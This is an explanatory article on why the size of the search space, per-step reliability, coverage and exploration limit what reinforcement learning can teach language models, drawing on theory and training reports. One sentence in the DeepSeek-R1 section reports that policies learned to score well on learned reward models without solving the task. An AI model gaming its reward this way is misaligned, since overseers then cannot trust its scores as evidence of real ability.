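# How the size of the search space limits what reinforcement learning can reach

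## How trial-and-error learning works and how to count what it searches

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system acts, receives a score for the result, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Researchers have used it to build programs that play Go and video games, and AI companies now use it to train language models in mathematics and programming. The system can learn without being shown a correct solution, as long as there is a way to recognise one.

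The raw number of ways to attempt a task is a poor guide to whether reinforcement learning can master it. Each further decision multiplies that number, so a task of any real length has more possibilities than all the world's computers could try. A system that depends on luck for its first success may never get one, and without a success it has nothing to strengthen. This suggests that reinforcement learning will do well on short tasks with clear answers and stall on long, open-ended work, but whether that follows depends on what one counts.

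### Attempt, reward, adjustment

Foster and Rakhlin (2023) describe the standard setting in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*. A learner faces a task that takes a fixed number of decisions, called the horizon and written H. At each decision, it observes the current situation and picks an action. The situation then changes, and the learner may receive a reward. The learner picks actions using a policy, a rule that gives every available action a probability. One run through all H decisions is an attempt, also called an "episode", "rollout" or "trajectory". Between attempts, the learner adjusts the policy to try to raise the average total reward per attempt.

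A language model fits this setting with little change. It writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. The situation is the text so far, and the action is choosing the next token. The network is the policy because it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. An attempt is one complete answer.

*Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) gives the update that the usual methods share. For each answer, the training program computes the change to the network's parameters that would make that answer more probable. It scales that change by the answer's "advantage", which is its reward relative to some reference level, and applies the result. An answer becomes more likely if its advantage is positive, becomes less likely if it is negative, and contributes nothing to the update if it is zero.

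An outcome reward scores only the final result of an attempt. A process reward also scores intermediate steps, so a failed attempt can still earn credit for a good first half. Outcome rewards are easier to produce because a program called a verifier can often compute them, by comparing the final number with an answer key or running the submitted code against tests. Grading the steps takes a lot of labour, and Feng, Jain and colleagues (2025) observe in *Don't Waste Mistakes* that researchers have made little progress in automating it accurately.

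*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) gives an unusually full account of one such training run by the Chinese company DeepSeek. The company started from a base model, meaning a language model before reinforcement learning. In each training step, it drew 32 questions, sampled 16 answers to each, and checked the answers by fixed rules. Answers could be up to 32,768 tokens long, and up to 65,536 late in training. After 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%. The company did not use learned outcome or process reward models because it had seen policies find ways to score well on them without solving the task.

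Those 5.3 million attempts covered the question set only 1.6 times, so the model answered the average question about 26 times in the whole run. Progress on the hardest questions must have come largely from practice on easier ones. Trainers can arrange for this deliberately with a curriculum, which orders or mixes tasks so that the easier ones prepare the model for the harder ones.

New strategies enter this loop mostly by chance. Because the policy assigns probabilities to answers, it sometimes produces an unusual one, which becomes more likely if it earns a reward. Orney and colleagues point out that the standard algorithms do not explicitly reward exploration, that is, trying actions the policy does not yet favour to learn what they lead to. The verifier can score only the strategies that the policy samples, so it almost never scores very unlikely ones.

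### Counting the possibilities

With A possible actions at each of H decisions, the search space contains A^H different attempts. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and an answer of 1,000 tokens, that is 100,000^1,000 = 10^5,000 sequences, compared with roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. By the same count, DeepSeek's answers, at their first length limit, came from a space of about 10^163,840 sequences, and the company sampled fewer than 10^7 of them.

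Yet 15.6% of the base model's AIME answers were already correct before any reinforcement learning, so the count is clearly a flawed measure of difficulty.

Counting 10^5000 possible sequences wrongly treats them all alike. Almost all of them are gibberish, to which a language model gives next to no probability. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measure this with the branching factor, the number of equally likely next tokens that would carry the same uncertainty, on average, as the model's real distribution. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the factor could be as high as 100,000. At the start of an answer, they found factors as low as 12 for a base model and 1.2 for a version trained further to follow instructions, and the factor usually fell as the text went on.

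Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, examined over a million tokens from the reasoning of Qwen3-8B, a small model, on AIME problems. About half the tokens were almost certain given the preceding text. Only a fifth were roughly as uncertain as a coin toss, or more so, and these tended to be words such as "however", "suppose" and "since", where the reasoning can go in different directions. When the researchers limited the training updates to that fifth, the 8B model did about as well as with updates on all tokens, and a 32B model did considerably better. So an answer of 1,000 tokens seems to contain closer to 200 real decisions.

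Putting these smaller numbers into the formula still gives a very large search space. Two hundred coin tosses allow 2^200, or about 10^60, different answers, and a branching factor of 1.2 over 1,000 tokens allows about 10^79. Both figures are rough, but no refinement will make them small enough for a computer to work through. The count also leaves out how many of the possible answers are right, and there can be many, since a proof can be worded in a great many ways and still be correct.

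### The wait for a first success

The success probability, p, is the chance that one attempt by the current policy earns the reward. If attempts are independent and p stays the same, the average number of attempts up to and including the first success is 1/p. A model with p = 1/1,000 therefore needs 1,000 attempts on average, whether the search space has 10^50 members or 10^5000. After 1,000 attempts, there is still a 37% chance that it has not succeeded, and it takes about 3,000 attempts to reduce that chance to 5%.

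The full size of the search space determines p only when the policy picks every action with equal probability. In that case, p is the number of correct sequences divided by A^H. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) notes that even tokens drawn at random from the dictionary would eventually spell out correct reasoning, though not in any feasible amount of time. For policies between this extreme and a competent model, the difficulty of the search depends on how much probability the policy already gives to good answers, which theorists call coverage.

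*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reports p for Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs. It was 0.9 on a function that adds one to every number in a list, 0.17 on one that sums the odd numbers in even positions, and 0.005 on one that undoes a simple scrambling of text. The average waits for a correct program are therefore about 1.1, 6 and 200 attempts. With 100,000 choices per token, a ten-token line of code has 10^50 candidates, yet Codex got such a line right nine times in ten.

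### What length does to the success probability

Length still matters because p can fall as tasks get longer. If a task has H steps that must all be right, and the policy gets each step right with probability q regardless of what happened before, then p = q^H.

| Reliability per step (q) | Success over 50 steps | Average wait, in attempts | Success over 100 steps | Average wait, in attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
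| 50% | 1 in 10^15 | 10^15 | 1 in 10^30 | 10^30 |
| 90% | 0.5% | 194 | 0.003% | 37,600 |
| 99% | 61% | 1.7 | 37% | 2.7 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 1.1 | 90% | 1.1 |

The wait grows exponentially with the number of steps, so doubling the length squares it. Each step multiplies the wait by 1/q, whereas it multiplied the raw count by A. At 90% reliability, each further step makes the wait 1.11 times as long. The top row shows a blind guesser with two options per step, as in the "combination lock" that theorists use as their standard bad case.

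Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, invert the formula to calculate how many steps a task can have before the chance of success drops to one half. The limit is about 7 steps at 90% per-step reliability, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the manageable task about ten times longer, so progress that looks small on short tests can be large on long tasks.

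All of this assumes that the steps are independent and equally reliable, and that no mistake is ever repaired. Sinha and colleagues state both assumptions, then show that real models violate the first. Their test gives the model a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99, names one word per turn, and asks for the running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. When answering without intermediate reasoning, all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, yet the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. When the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns, accuracy on later turns dropped further, so success fell faster than a constant q would predict. Earlier mistakes did not have this effect on models that write out their reasoning before answering, and the strongest one tested, GPT-5, carried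 out over 2,100 steps in a single turn.

The formula q^H underestimates the chance of success on many long tasks because it assumes that every step must be right and that mistakes can't be repaired. If every token in a 3,000-token answer had to be right, getting the answer right 78% of the time would require a reliability above 99.99% per token. A likelier explanation for scores like DeepSeek's is that most tokens can vary without harm and that the model can go back and correct a mistake. During training, its answers began to contain the word "wait", followed by a fresh look at an earlier step, far more often than before.

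### When every attempt fails

A low p does more than lengthen the wait. In the most common training methods, the policy learns nothing while it waits.

DeepSeek used one of these methods, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which judges each answer against other answers to the same question. The program samples a group of answers, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If rewards are 1 or 0 and exactly one of 16 answers is right, that answer gets an advantage of about +3.9 and each wrong one gets about −0.26. The update therefore pushes strongly towards the right answer and weakly away from each wrong one. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and there is no update for that question. The same happens when all 16 are right, as *F-GRPO* (2026) explains.

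If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.001, the chance that a group of 16 attempts contains a success is 1 − 0.999^16, or about 1.6%, so only about one group in 63 provides a training signal. A training step of 32 questions this hard would contain, on average, half a useful group. At p = 0.1, about 81% of groups contain both successes and failures, and at p = 0.5 nearly all do. Group-based training therefore gets most of its signal from questions that the policy sometimes gets right, which is a practical argument for a curriculum.

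The waste is large in practice. Feng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on mathematics problems with groups of 16 attempts. Every attempt failed in nearly 45% of the groups early in training, and in about 35% at the end. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that as the policy improves, it always gets more of the questions right, and these yield no update either. A popular variant called DAPO discards both kinds of group before the update, but *NGRPO* (2025) objects that this leaves the all-wrong groups unused.

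GRPO's update vanishes when every answer in a group is wrong, but this is partly a quirk of GRPO. Feng and colleagues built an alternative, LENS, that penalises a wrong answer more heavily the more confident the model was in it. The answers in an all-wrong group then have different scores, so the update no longer vanishes. LENS beat GRPO on a standard mathematics benchmark, with most of the gain on the harder problems, though the test covered just two small models. Still, penalising failures this way only makes the model less confident in particular wrong answers, without showing it where the right one is.

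Other remedies run into the same difficulty. The method of Orney and colleagues scores a set of answers by multiplying their average reward by the diversity of their strategies. A novel failure can therefore earn credit, but only if another answer in the set succeeds, because an average reward of zero makes the whole product zero. PPO, the older algorithm that GRPO simplifies, uses a second network to predict the reward, which avoids an advantage of exactly zero. But if that network has been trained only on failures for some kind of question, it should soon predict failure there, and the advantage shrinks towards zero as well.

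### What repeated sampling can show about p

A single attempt at a hard problem gives almost no information about p, the probability that an attempt succeeds. Researchers therefore usually measure pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. For a single problem, the chance of passing is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Chen and colleagues made the measure standard. Codex solved 28.8% of their 164 programming problems with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with 100. If p had been 0.288 on every problem, 100 attempts would have solved practically all of them. About 30% stayed unsolved, so p must have varied widely between problems, which the one-attempt average doesn't show.

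Estimating p from a sample and putting the estimate into the formula above gives a result that is too low on average. To avoid this bias, they drew n = 200 attempts, counted the c correct ones, and computed the chance that k attempts picked at random from the 200 would include at least one correct attempt. That chance is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With one success in 200 and k = 100, it is 50%, whereas putting p = 1/200 into the earlier formula gives 39%.

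Whether a problem looks out of reach can also depend on the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks a token other than the most likely one. For one of the smaller Codex models, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred.

A model can fail all k attempts at a problem even if p is above zero. If p were 3/k, all k attempts would still fail about 5% of the time, so k failures show, at 95% confidence, that p is below roughly 3/k. This bound is 2.3% for k = 128 and 0.3% for k = 1,024, the largest number that Yue and colleagues mention as realistic. A model with p just under 0.3% would need about 340 attempts on average to get its first success, and a training run can easily include that many. If a trained model later solves the problem, pass@k results can't establish whether training created the ability or raised a p of, say, 0.2% that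 the earlier test had too few attempts to detect.

A correct answer can also come from guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would be right once in 1,000 tries and would get about 64% of the problems right at least once at k = 1,024. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading the reasoning behind the rare successes. They could reach a clear verdict on six of the 2024 AIME problems that their base model solved less than 5% of the time, and for five of those, at least one correct answer came from sound reasoning.

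## What is proved about learning from scratch

A learner that starts from scratch has no preference among its actions, so at first it can only choose at random. Theorists can prove how many attempts such a learner needs. Even when two tasks have the same horizon and number of actions, one can require a few dozen attempts and the other more than all the world's computers could make. Much of the difference comes from how much the learner can learn from a failed attempt.

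### The combination lock

*Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) traces the combination lock to a 1993 paper by Koenig and Simmons. In the version Foster and Rakhlin give, the learner makes H decisions, each between two actions. The correct action moves it one step along a chain, and the wrong one sends it to a dead end. The only reward is at the end of the chain, so the learner receives it only if all H choices are correct.

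A learner that chooses at random opens a lock of H steps with probability 1/2^H on each attempt, so it needs 2^H attempts on average. That is about a million attempts for 20 steps and about 10^12 for 40. At a million attempts per second, the 40-step lock would take around 13 days and an 80-step lock around 38 billion years.

Now suppose the learner notes the step at which each attempt failed. With only two actions, a failure at step 7 proves that the other action is correct there. The learner keeps every action that has worked, switches the one that failed, and tries again. Each failure reveals the correct action at one more step, so the learner needs at most H + 1 attempts, which is 21 for the 20-step lock and 41 for the 40-step one. About half of its first guesses will be right, so the average is about 11 attempts for the 20-step lock and 21 for the 40-step one. With A actions per step,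 each failure rules out one action at one step, and the maximum becomes H(A − 1) + 1.

The lock is the same in both cases, and the learner can see the dead end in both, but many common algorithms make no use of it. One of them, ε-greedy, takes the action it currently rates highest, except in a small share of cases where it picks at random. Before the first reward it rates all actions equally, so all of its choices are random. Uchendu and colleagues point out that the exponential cost applies to every method that explores uniformly while its estimates are all zero. Foster and Rakhlin note that on problems with a single decision, ε-greedy is slower than the best methods but still works. The exponential cost arises only when a reward depends on a long run of correct choices.

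### When the learner can see where it is

The usual remedy is optimism, which means treating whatever the learner has not yet tried as if it might be good. Foster and Rakhlin explain one such algorithm, UCB-VI. It counts how often the learner has taken each action in each state and uses the counts to estimate where the action leads. Then it works backwards from the last decision, giving every action a value that is the sum of its immediate reward, the estimated value of the states that follow, and a bonus. After n trials of an action, the bonus is proportional to 1/√n, so it is largest for actions the learner has hardly tried. At each step the learner takes the action with the highest value.

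On the lock, the untried action at the end of the explored part of the chain carries a large bonus. The backward calculation passes this bonus back to the earlier steps, so the learner goes straight there and takes that action.

Dann and Brunskill (2015), in *Sample Complexity of Episodic Fixed-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, give bounds for tasks with S visible states, A actions and horizon H. Their optimistic algorithm does worse than the best policy by more than ε on at most about S²AH²/ε² attempts, ignoring constants and logarithms. They also prove that every algorithm needs at least about SAH²/ε² attempts on some tasks. Their proof uses a task made of many separate one-decision problems, where testing an action in one gives no information about the others. The two bounds differ by a factor of S, and the gap is smaller when each state can lead to only a few others.

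Both bounds are polynomial, so they grow far more slowly with length than the number of attempts needed under random trying. If the number of states stays fixed, doubling the horizon multiplies the bounds by four. A lock that is twice as long also has twice as many states, so its upper bound grows about sixteenfold, whereas random trying would need the square of the original number of attempts.

A language model has as many states as there are possible texts. A number of attempts proportional to S, the number of states, is therefore no better than trying everything. The learner has to generalise, applying what it learned in one state to others that resemble it. Neural networks are good at this, but Foster and Rakhlin show that a small number of attempts can't be guaranteed just because the learner's family of models contains the right answer. The task must also have further structure.

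### When observations hide progress

*When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) describes a lock in which a wrong action moves the learner permanently from a good track to a bad one, and the attempt continues. The two tracks look identical until the last step, and only the good one ends in a reward. A missing reward therefore shows that the learner made at least one mistake, but not at which step.

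No algorithm can do better on this lock than trying sequences one by one, because all failures look the same and each rules out only the sequence just tried. If the correct sequence is equally likely to be any of the A^H possibilities, n attempts will find it with probability at most n/A^H. An even chance of success therefore takes about A^H/2 attempts. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, prove that this is also the worst case, to within one attempt, for any task in which chance plays no part.

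Searching systematically helps very little on a 20-step lock with two actions per step. A learner that never repeats a failed sequence has an even chance of success after 524,288 attempts, and blind guessing reaches the same chance after about 727,000.

Detailed observations can still fail to show a learner whether it is making progress. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari, 2025) discusses a lock in which every state can produce an exponentially large number of different observations. Each observation belongs to only one state, so in principle it identifies where the learner is. But the learner almost never sees the same observation twice, much as a camera never takes exactly the same picture twice. It therefore can't recognise a state or notice that it has left the right track, and it again needs exponentially many samples. If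 the learner starts with a manageable list of rules for reading the state from the observation, and one of them is right, it needs only polynomially many.

Liu and colleagues prove that a polynomial number of attempts is enough for tasks in which the observations carry at least a minimum of information about the hidden state. They also show that the learner needs more attempts when the observations carry less information, and that no algorithm can avoid this. If it takes m observations in a row to identify the state, their bound includes a factor of A^m, and on some tasks every algorithm needs at least about A^(m−1) attempts. The exponent then depends on the number of observations needed to identify the state, which may be much smaller than the number in the whole task.

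For example, a 100-step lock might have two possible actions at each step and a light that turns green after every ten correct steps. A learner choosing actions at random gets through the first ten steps in 1,024 attempts on average. It can then repeat those ten actions and work on the next ten, so the whole lock takes about 10,240 attempts. Without the light, it would take about 10^30.

These results concern the number of attempts, not computing time. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm, like every other algorithm for large classes of such tasks, takes too much computation to be practical.

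### The effective horizon

Deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, mostly explores at random. Random exploration is exponentially slow in the worst case, yet deep reinforcement learning has learned many games. Laidlaw and colleagues looked for a measure that would distinguish between the tasks it can and can't learn.

The analysis starts with a simple procedure called Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP). To choose the first action, GORP lists every possible sequence of k actions. For each sequence, it makes m attempts that begin with those k actions and continue at random, and it averages the rewards. It keeps the first action of the best sequence, then chooses the next action the same way until it has fixed all H actions. If A actions are available at each step, GORP makes H × A^k × m attempts in total, or H × A^(k + log_A m).

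The effective horizon, H_eff, is the smallest possible value of k + log_A m_k, where m_k is the lowest m that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy with sequences of length k. GORP then uses H × A^(H_eff) attempts. This is an upper bound on the number of attempts needed, because another procedure may need far fewer. For example, the visible lock's effective horizon is about as long as its full horizon, but a learner that notes where it failed needs at most H + 1 attempts.

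If we change the lock to give one point immediately for each correct action, its effective horizon is short and barely grows with H. It is just as short if the learner receives the total only at the end, so late rewards don't make a task hard by this measure. With partial credit, attempts that begin with the right action score higher on average, even when every later action is random, so the learner can identify that action by comparing average scores. The original lock gives no partial credit, so almost every average is zero.

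Laidlaw and colleagues calculate an effective horizon of at most 10.2 for the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, with three actions per step. Learning would take more than 10^25 steps of play under the worst-case formula, but two standard deep-learning algorithms, PPO and DQN, each needed fewer than 1.5 million.

They then tested the measure on 155 short tasks without chance events: 67 from Atari games, 55 levels from Procgen, a set of generated games, and 33 small grid worlds. The horizons ranged from 10 to 200 steps. A program listed every state of every task, so the researchers could calculate exactly what each theory predicted. With five million steps on each task, PPO found an optimal policy in 95 tasks and DQN in 117.

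In 104 of the tasks, the best action in every state was the one with the highest average reward when all later actions were random. PPO solved 80 of these 104, but only 15 of the other 51.

| How well each formula predicted results | Worst case, A^H | Effective horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the steps PPO needed | 0.24 | 0.81 |
| Rank correlation with the steps DQN needed | 0.15 | 0.74 |
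| Correct on whether PPO would succeed | 63% | 86% |
| Correct on whether DQN would succeed | 76% | 86% |

The worst-case formula was almost useless for predicting success. Always predicting success would have been right 61% of the time for PPO and 75% for DQN. The effective horizon did much better for PPO, but its lead for DQN is less impressive because two older measures reached 85% accuracy. The effective horizon was also weaker at predicting how much a learner gains from added intermediate rewards, with a correlation of 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. One of the older measures reached 0.70 for DQN.

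Laidlaw and colleagues also note that the measure covers only tasks without chance events, ignores generalisation between similar states, and is hard to calculate without a complete table of the task. GORP can, however, replace its random continuations with those of a trained policy, and a base model would enter the formula as that policy.

### Restarting from chosen states

A learner that always begins at the first step must get through the early part of a task before it can practise the later part. If it could start on the good track one step from the end of the lock, it would find the last action in at most two attempts. It could then start two steps from the end, and so on back to the beginning, solving the whole lock in at most 2H attempts even if the observations gave no sign of progress.

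Uchendu and colleagues built a training method on this idea. An existing policy, the guide, makes the first decisions of each attempt, and the learner makes the rest. At first the guide takes the learner almost to the end, and it hands over earlier as the learner improves. They prove that the number of attempts needed is then polynomial, even with ε-greedy exploration, provided that the guide visits the states on the best route often enough. The guide may choose poorly in those states. On the lock, though, a guide that acts at random reaches the last state only about once in 2^H attempts, so a useful guide must already get most of the sequence right.

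A decent guide can improve learning a lot. In one simulation, a robot arm earned a reward only when it lifted an object. With 20 recorded demonstrations, a standard algorithm never learned to lift it. With a guide trained on the same 20 demonstrations, it succeeded 91% of the time. With 200 demonstrations, both versions reached 92%, so the guide helped only when demonstrations were scarce.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues studied which kinds of restart are enough for a learner to find the best policy in a given class when a task has too many states to list. Letting the learner return to any state it has already seen doesn't help in general, because it may never come across a useful one. In their example, bad states produce so many more observations than good ones that the number of samples needed stays exponential even if the learner can test any action in any state it chooses.

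Another kind of restart draws the starting state from a given distribution that covers the whole task. An older result shows that this keeps the effort of learning polynomial if the class of policies is rich enough: for every policy in the class and every step, the class must also contain that policy with its choices at that step improved as much as possible. Without such a condition, restarts may not help at all. Krishnamurthy and colleagues add decoy states to the lock, which follow the same track as the good states but give the reward for the opposite final action. The learner can't tell decoys from good states, so whatever sequence of actions it tries after a restart, it gets the reward exactly half the time.

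Combining the two kinds of restart solves the problem, at least when each observation belongs to a single hidden state and the distribution covers the task well. A learner that can return to the same observation can test it repeatedly until it identifies the hidden state.

That left the case in which the policy class contains the best policy but the learner has only the covering distribution. Li (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with μ-Resets*, finds that the number of samples needed is still exponential in H if the distribution merely covers every state that some policy would visit. If the distribution meets a stricter condition, giving enough weight to every state that can be reached from any state in one action, the exponent falls from H to about √H. The method splits the task into √H blocks of √H steps each and learns the last block first. It tries actions at random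 within each block, and errors build up only from one block to the next.

This is a big improvement in theory, but the number of attempts is still too large to be practical. With 100 steps, two actions and the degree of coverage in Li's example, the main factor in the guarantee is about 10^24 attempts, compared with 2^100, or about 10^30, possible sequences.

Li also gives a recursive lock to show that the √H can't be improved. The learner has to enter the same secret key, √H actions long, in every block. Decoys prevent it from finding the key one action at a time by working backwards from the end. On the real track in block k, finishing the key correctly gives a reward with probability 4^(−k), and a mistake gives none. On the decoy track, a mistake gives a reward with probability 4^(−k−1), while finishing the key only leads into the next block. Restarts land on decoys four times as often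 as on real states, so correct actions lose as much reward on the decoys as they gain on the real track. The average reward stays the same unless the learner also enters the entire key correctly in the next block, which a random guess does once in 2^√H attempts. The last block has no working decoys, but its reward is so rare that detecting it takes exponentially many attempts in √H.

Li proves the upper bound in full but only sketches the proofs of the lower bounds. Li also states that the results came from GPT-5.6 Pro, an OpenAI model. The results deserve some caution until others have checked them.

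### From the worst case to ordinary tasks

A worst-case lower bound means that every algorithm needs a great many attempts on at least one task in a given class. For the hidden lock, this holds however clever the algorithm is and however fast its computer. A password prompt that only accepts or rejects each guess is a real example, and a more intelligent guesser has no advantage if the password is truly random. So no method is guaranteed to learn every long task with a single reward at the end. A learner that succeeds on one either got clues from the task or started with useful knowledge.

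The bound doesn't show how common such tasks are. Liu and colleagues make this point about their own subject, where large classes of tasks turned out to be tractable even though exponential lower bounds had been known for years. Freeway is far from the worst case, and so are most of the tasks that PPO solved. But the full set of 155 tasks isn't a random sample of the work people do. They are popular benchmarks, mostly games, and game designers usually want players to notice when they are making progress. The share that PPO solved is therefore weak evidence about other kinds of work, such as research projects.

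The positive results are also difficult to apply to real tasks, because they depend on conditions that are hard to check, such as informative observations or good coverage. Foster and Rakhlin write that it remains unclear how much deliberate exploration matters in practice, and what role it will have now that systems start from powerful pre-trained models. They also note that existing guarantees for policy-gradient methods, which include PPO and GRPO, assume that the training data already cover the relevant states. A learner that starts from scratch on a long task doesn't have such data.

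## What is proved about training a language model on outcomes

Before reinforcement learning begins, the base model already gives some probability to good answers. Theorists have proved how the amount of training needed to learn from outcome rewards depends on that probability. The amount is moderate if the base model finds the right answer now and then, but it can grow exponentially with the answer's length if the model does no better than chance on a long answer, as it does for the hidden lock. The proofs rely on simplified models of training, and several of the simplifications make the problem harder than it usually is.

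### Coverage as a number

*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) measures coverage by comparing the base model with a target policy, which is the policy with the highest average reward after a penalty for moving away from the base model. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the logarithm of how many times more probable an answer is under the policy than under the base model, averaged over answers drawn from the policy. When β is small, the penalty for moving far from the base model is small.

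The target policy's probability for each answer is the base model's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. The coverage coefficient, C_cov, is the largest ratio, over all prompts and answers, of the target policy's probability to the base model's. It is roughly the number of answers one has to draw from the base model to get a good one, so a high coefficient means poor coverage.

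For example, suppose one answer earns a reward of 1, all others earn 0, and β is 0.1. If the base model gives the right answer once in 1,000 attempts, the target policy gives it about 96% of the time, and the coefficient is about 957. If the base model gives it once in a million attempts, the target policy gives it only about 2% of the time, because making that answer certain would incur a penalty of 0.1 × ln(1,000,000), or about 1.4, which is more than the reward of 1. The coefficient is then about 21,600. It can never exceed exp(R_max/β), where R_max is the largest possible reward, which is about 22,000 in this example.

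### Fewer checks, but not fewer samples

The number of answers a model generates during training is easy to confuse with the number that are checked. DeepSeek checked every answer it sampled, so the two numbers were equal. But checking an answer can take much more time or money than generating one if the check requires a person or a slow proof checker, and it may then be better to check only the most informative answers.

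A learner doesn't have to check every answer if answers have features in common. Suppose that d numbers describe each answer and that the reward is a weighted sum of them, with unknown weights. The learner can skip answers that closely resemble earlier ones, because checking them would teach it little. After enough varied checks, it can estimate the weights and predict the reward of answers it has never checked. Foster and colleagues cite an earlier algorithm, XPO, that needs about d²/ε² checks to come within ε of the target policy, however poor the base model's coverage is. But nobody knows how to carry out XPO's update efficiently.

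Predicting that an answer would be good still doesn't produce the answer. The main lower bound concerns tasks with a single prompt, Y possible answers and rewards of at most 1. It applies to any algorithm that always comes close to the target policy. If the algorithm uses fewer than Y/8 checks, then on some of these tasks it must draw a number of samples at least proportional to

min{ e^(β²d/2), e^(1/(2β)), C_cov }.

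In the proof, only one answer is good, the learner doesn't know which, and the base model rarely gives it. The learner may sample from any policy it can represent, but the good answer stays rare unless the policy's weights already point in almost exactly the right direction. The learner can either search blindly through possible weights, which accounts for the first term of the bound, or draw about C_cov answers from the base model. Once d is at least 1/β³, the first term no longer affects the bound.

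The middle term depends on the penalty. A strong penalty keeps the target policy close to the base model, so the learner never has to make very rare answers common. With β = 0.1 the middle term is only about 150, and the bound can't exceed that however poor the coverage is. With β = 0.01 it is about 5 × 10^21, so coverage usually determines the bound.

Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that keeps the numbers of samples and checks about as low as the theory allows. It first draws many pairs of answers from the base model and checks a pair only if its features differ enough from those of the pairs already checked. This limits the number of checked pairs, however many the algorithm draws. It then estimates the reward weights, draws more answers from the base model, and keeps each with a probability that rises exponentially with its estimated reward. It checks the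 answers it keeps, updates the estimate and repeats. The number of checks doesn't depend on coverage, while the number of samples grows in proportion to C_cov.

SpannerSampling still has to search after training, however. The finished policy draws answers from the base model and rejects most of them, so a single answer can take about C_cov samples. Ordinary training avoids this by changing the model. But Foster and colleagues prove, under a standard conjecture about hard logic problems, that no algorithm that explores only with policies of the usual form can guarantee both few checks and a manageable running time. A better training objective alone therefore can't solve the problem in general.

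### The base model barrier

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, analyse simple policy-gradient methods on a model that writes answers of N tokens, choosing each from k options. The model scores each option with a weighted sum of features of the prompt and the text so far, then turns the scores into probabilities. Training changes the weights but not the features, as if every layer of a network except the last were frozen.

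The analysis assumes that each prompt has exactly one correct answer. It also assumes a margin condition: some set of weights, scaled to length 1, scores the correct next token at least γ higher than any other when all earlier tokens are correct. A good policy therefore exists, and the question is how much training it takes to find it.

The model samples an answer and earns a reward only if every token is right. The weights change only after a success, which makes that answer more probable. If the sampling policy gives the correct answer with probability α, it takes about 1/α attempts to get one useful update. Reducing the error on such prompts to ε takes about 1/(αγ²ε) attempts, ignoring logarithmic factors.

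The learner needs fewer checks, about (1/α + 1/ε)/γ², if it tries the same prompt again after a failure. With α = 1% and ε = 5%, the part that depends on α and ε drops from 2,000 to 120. Late in training, the model's first attempt usually succeeds, so it rarely needs a long series of retries.

Real prompts differ in α. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu define the likelihood quantile to describe this spread. For a given ε, it is the largest α such that at most a share ε of prompts have a base-model success probability of α or less. If the prompts are sorted from hardest to easiest, it is the success probability a fraction ε of the way along.

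Suppose a base model has at least a 10% chance of success on 90% of prompts, a 0.1% chance on another 8%, and no better chance than blind guessing on the last 2%. If an answer has 20 tokens with 10 options for each, a blind guess is right once in 10^20 attempts. To cut the overall error to 5%, the learner must master some of the prompts where its chance was 0.1%, which takes about 1,000 tries each. To cut it to 1%, the learner must master some of the last group, which takes about 10^20 tries each. These figures leave out the factor 1/γ² and smaller corrections.

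This jump is the base model barrier. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that in the worst case it applies to every learner with outcome rewards, even one that can submit any answer for checking. Better pre-training doesn't remove it. With fewer than about 1/(γ²ε) worked examples, any pre-training method can leave a share ε of prompts at the level of blind guessing. With many more examples, ordinary pre-training brings the error down to about ε, so reinforcement learning can add little.

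They also ran a small simulation with answers of 128 tokens and 32 options per token. The prompts fell into 32 clusters, and on four of these the base model's success probability was below 10^-12. After about 4.1 million attempts with outcome rewards, it was still practically zero on all four. Direct successes were unlikely at those odds, so the result mainly shows that training on the other 28 clusters didn't help. But the clusters were built to point in separate directions, which left little for the model to transfer.

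The evidence from a real language model is weaker. The researchers sampled 64 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems from Qwen3-8B and from its base model. The trained model did better across most difficulty levels, but on the hardest problems both models had an estimated success probability of zero. Sixty-four failures are compatible with a true success probability of up to about 4.6%, so this result can't show that training failed to extend the range of problems the model can solve. Larger pass@k comparisons address that question more directly.

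### What process rewards change

The exponent disappears if the learner receives an accurate verdict after every token. As on the visible lock, it can then find the right choice at each step before moving to the next, so it never has to guess the whole answer at once.

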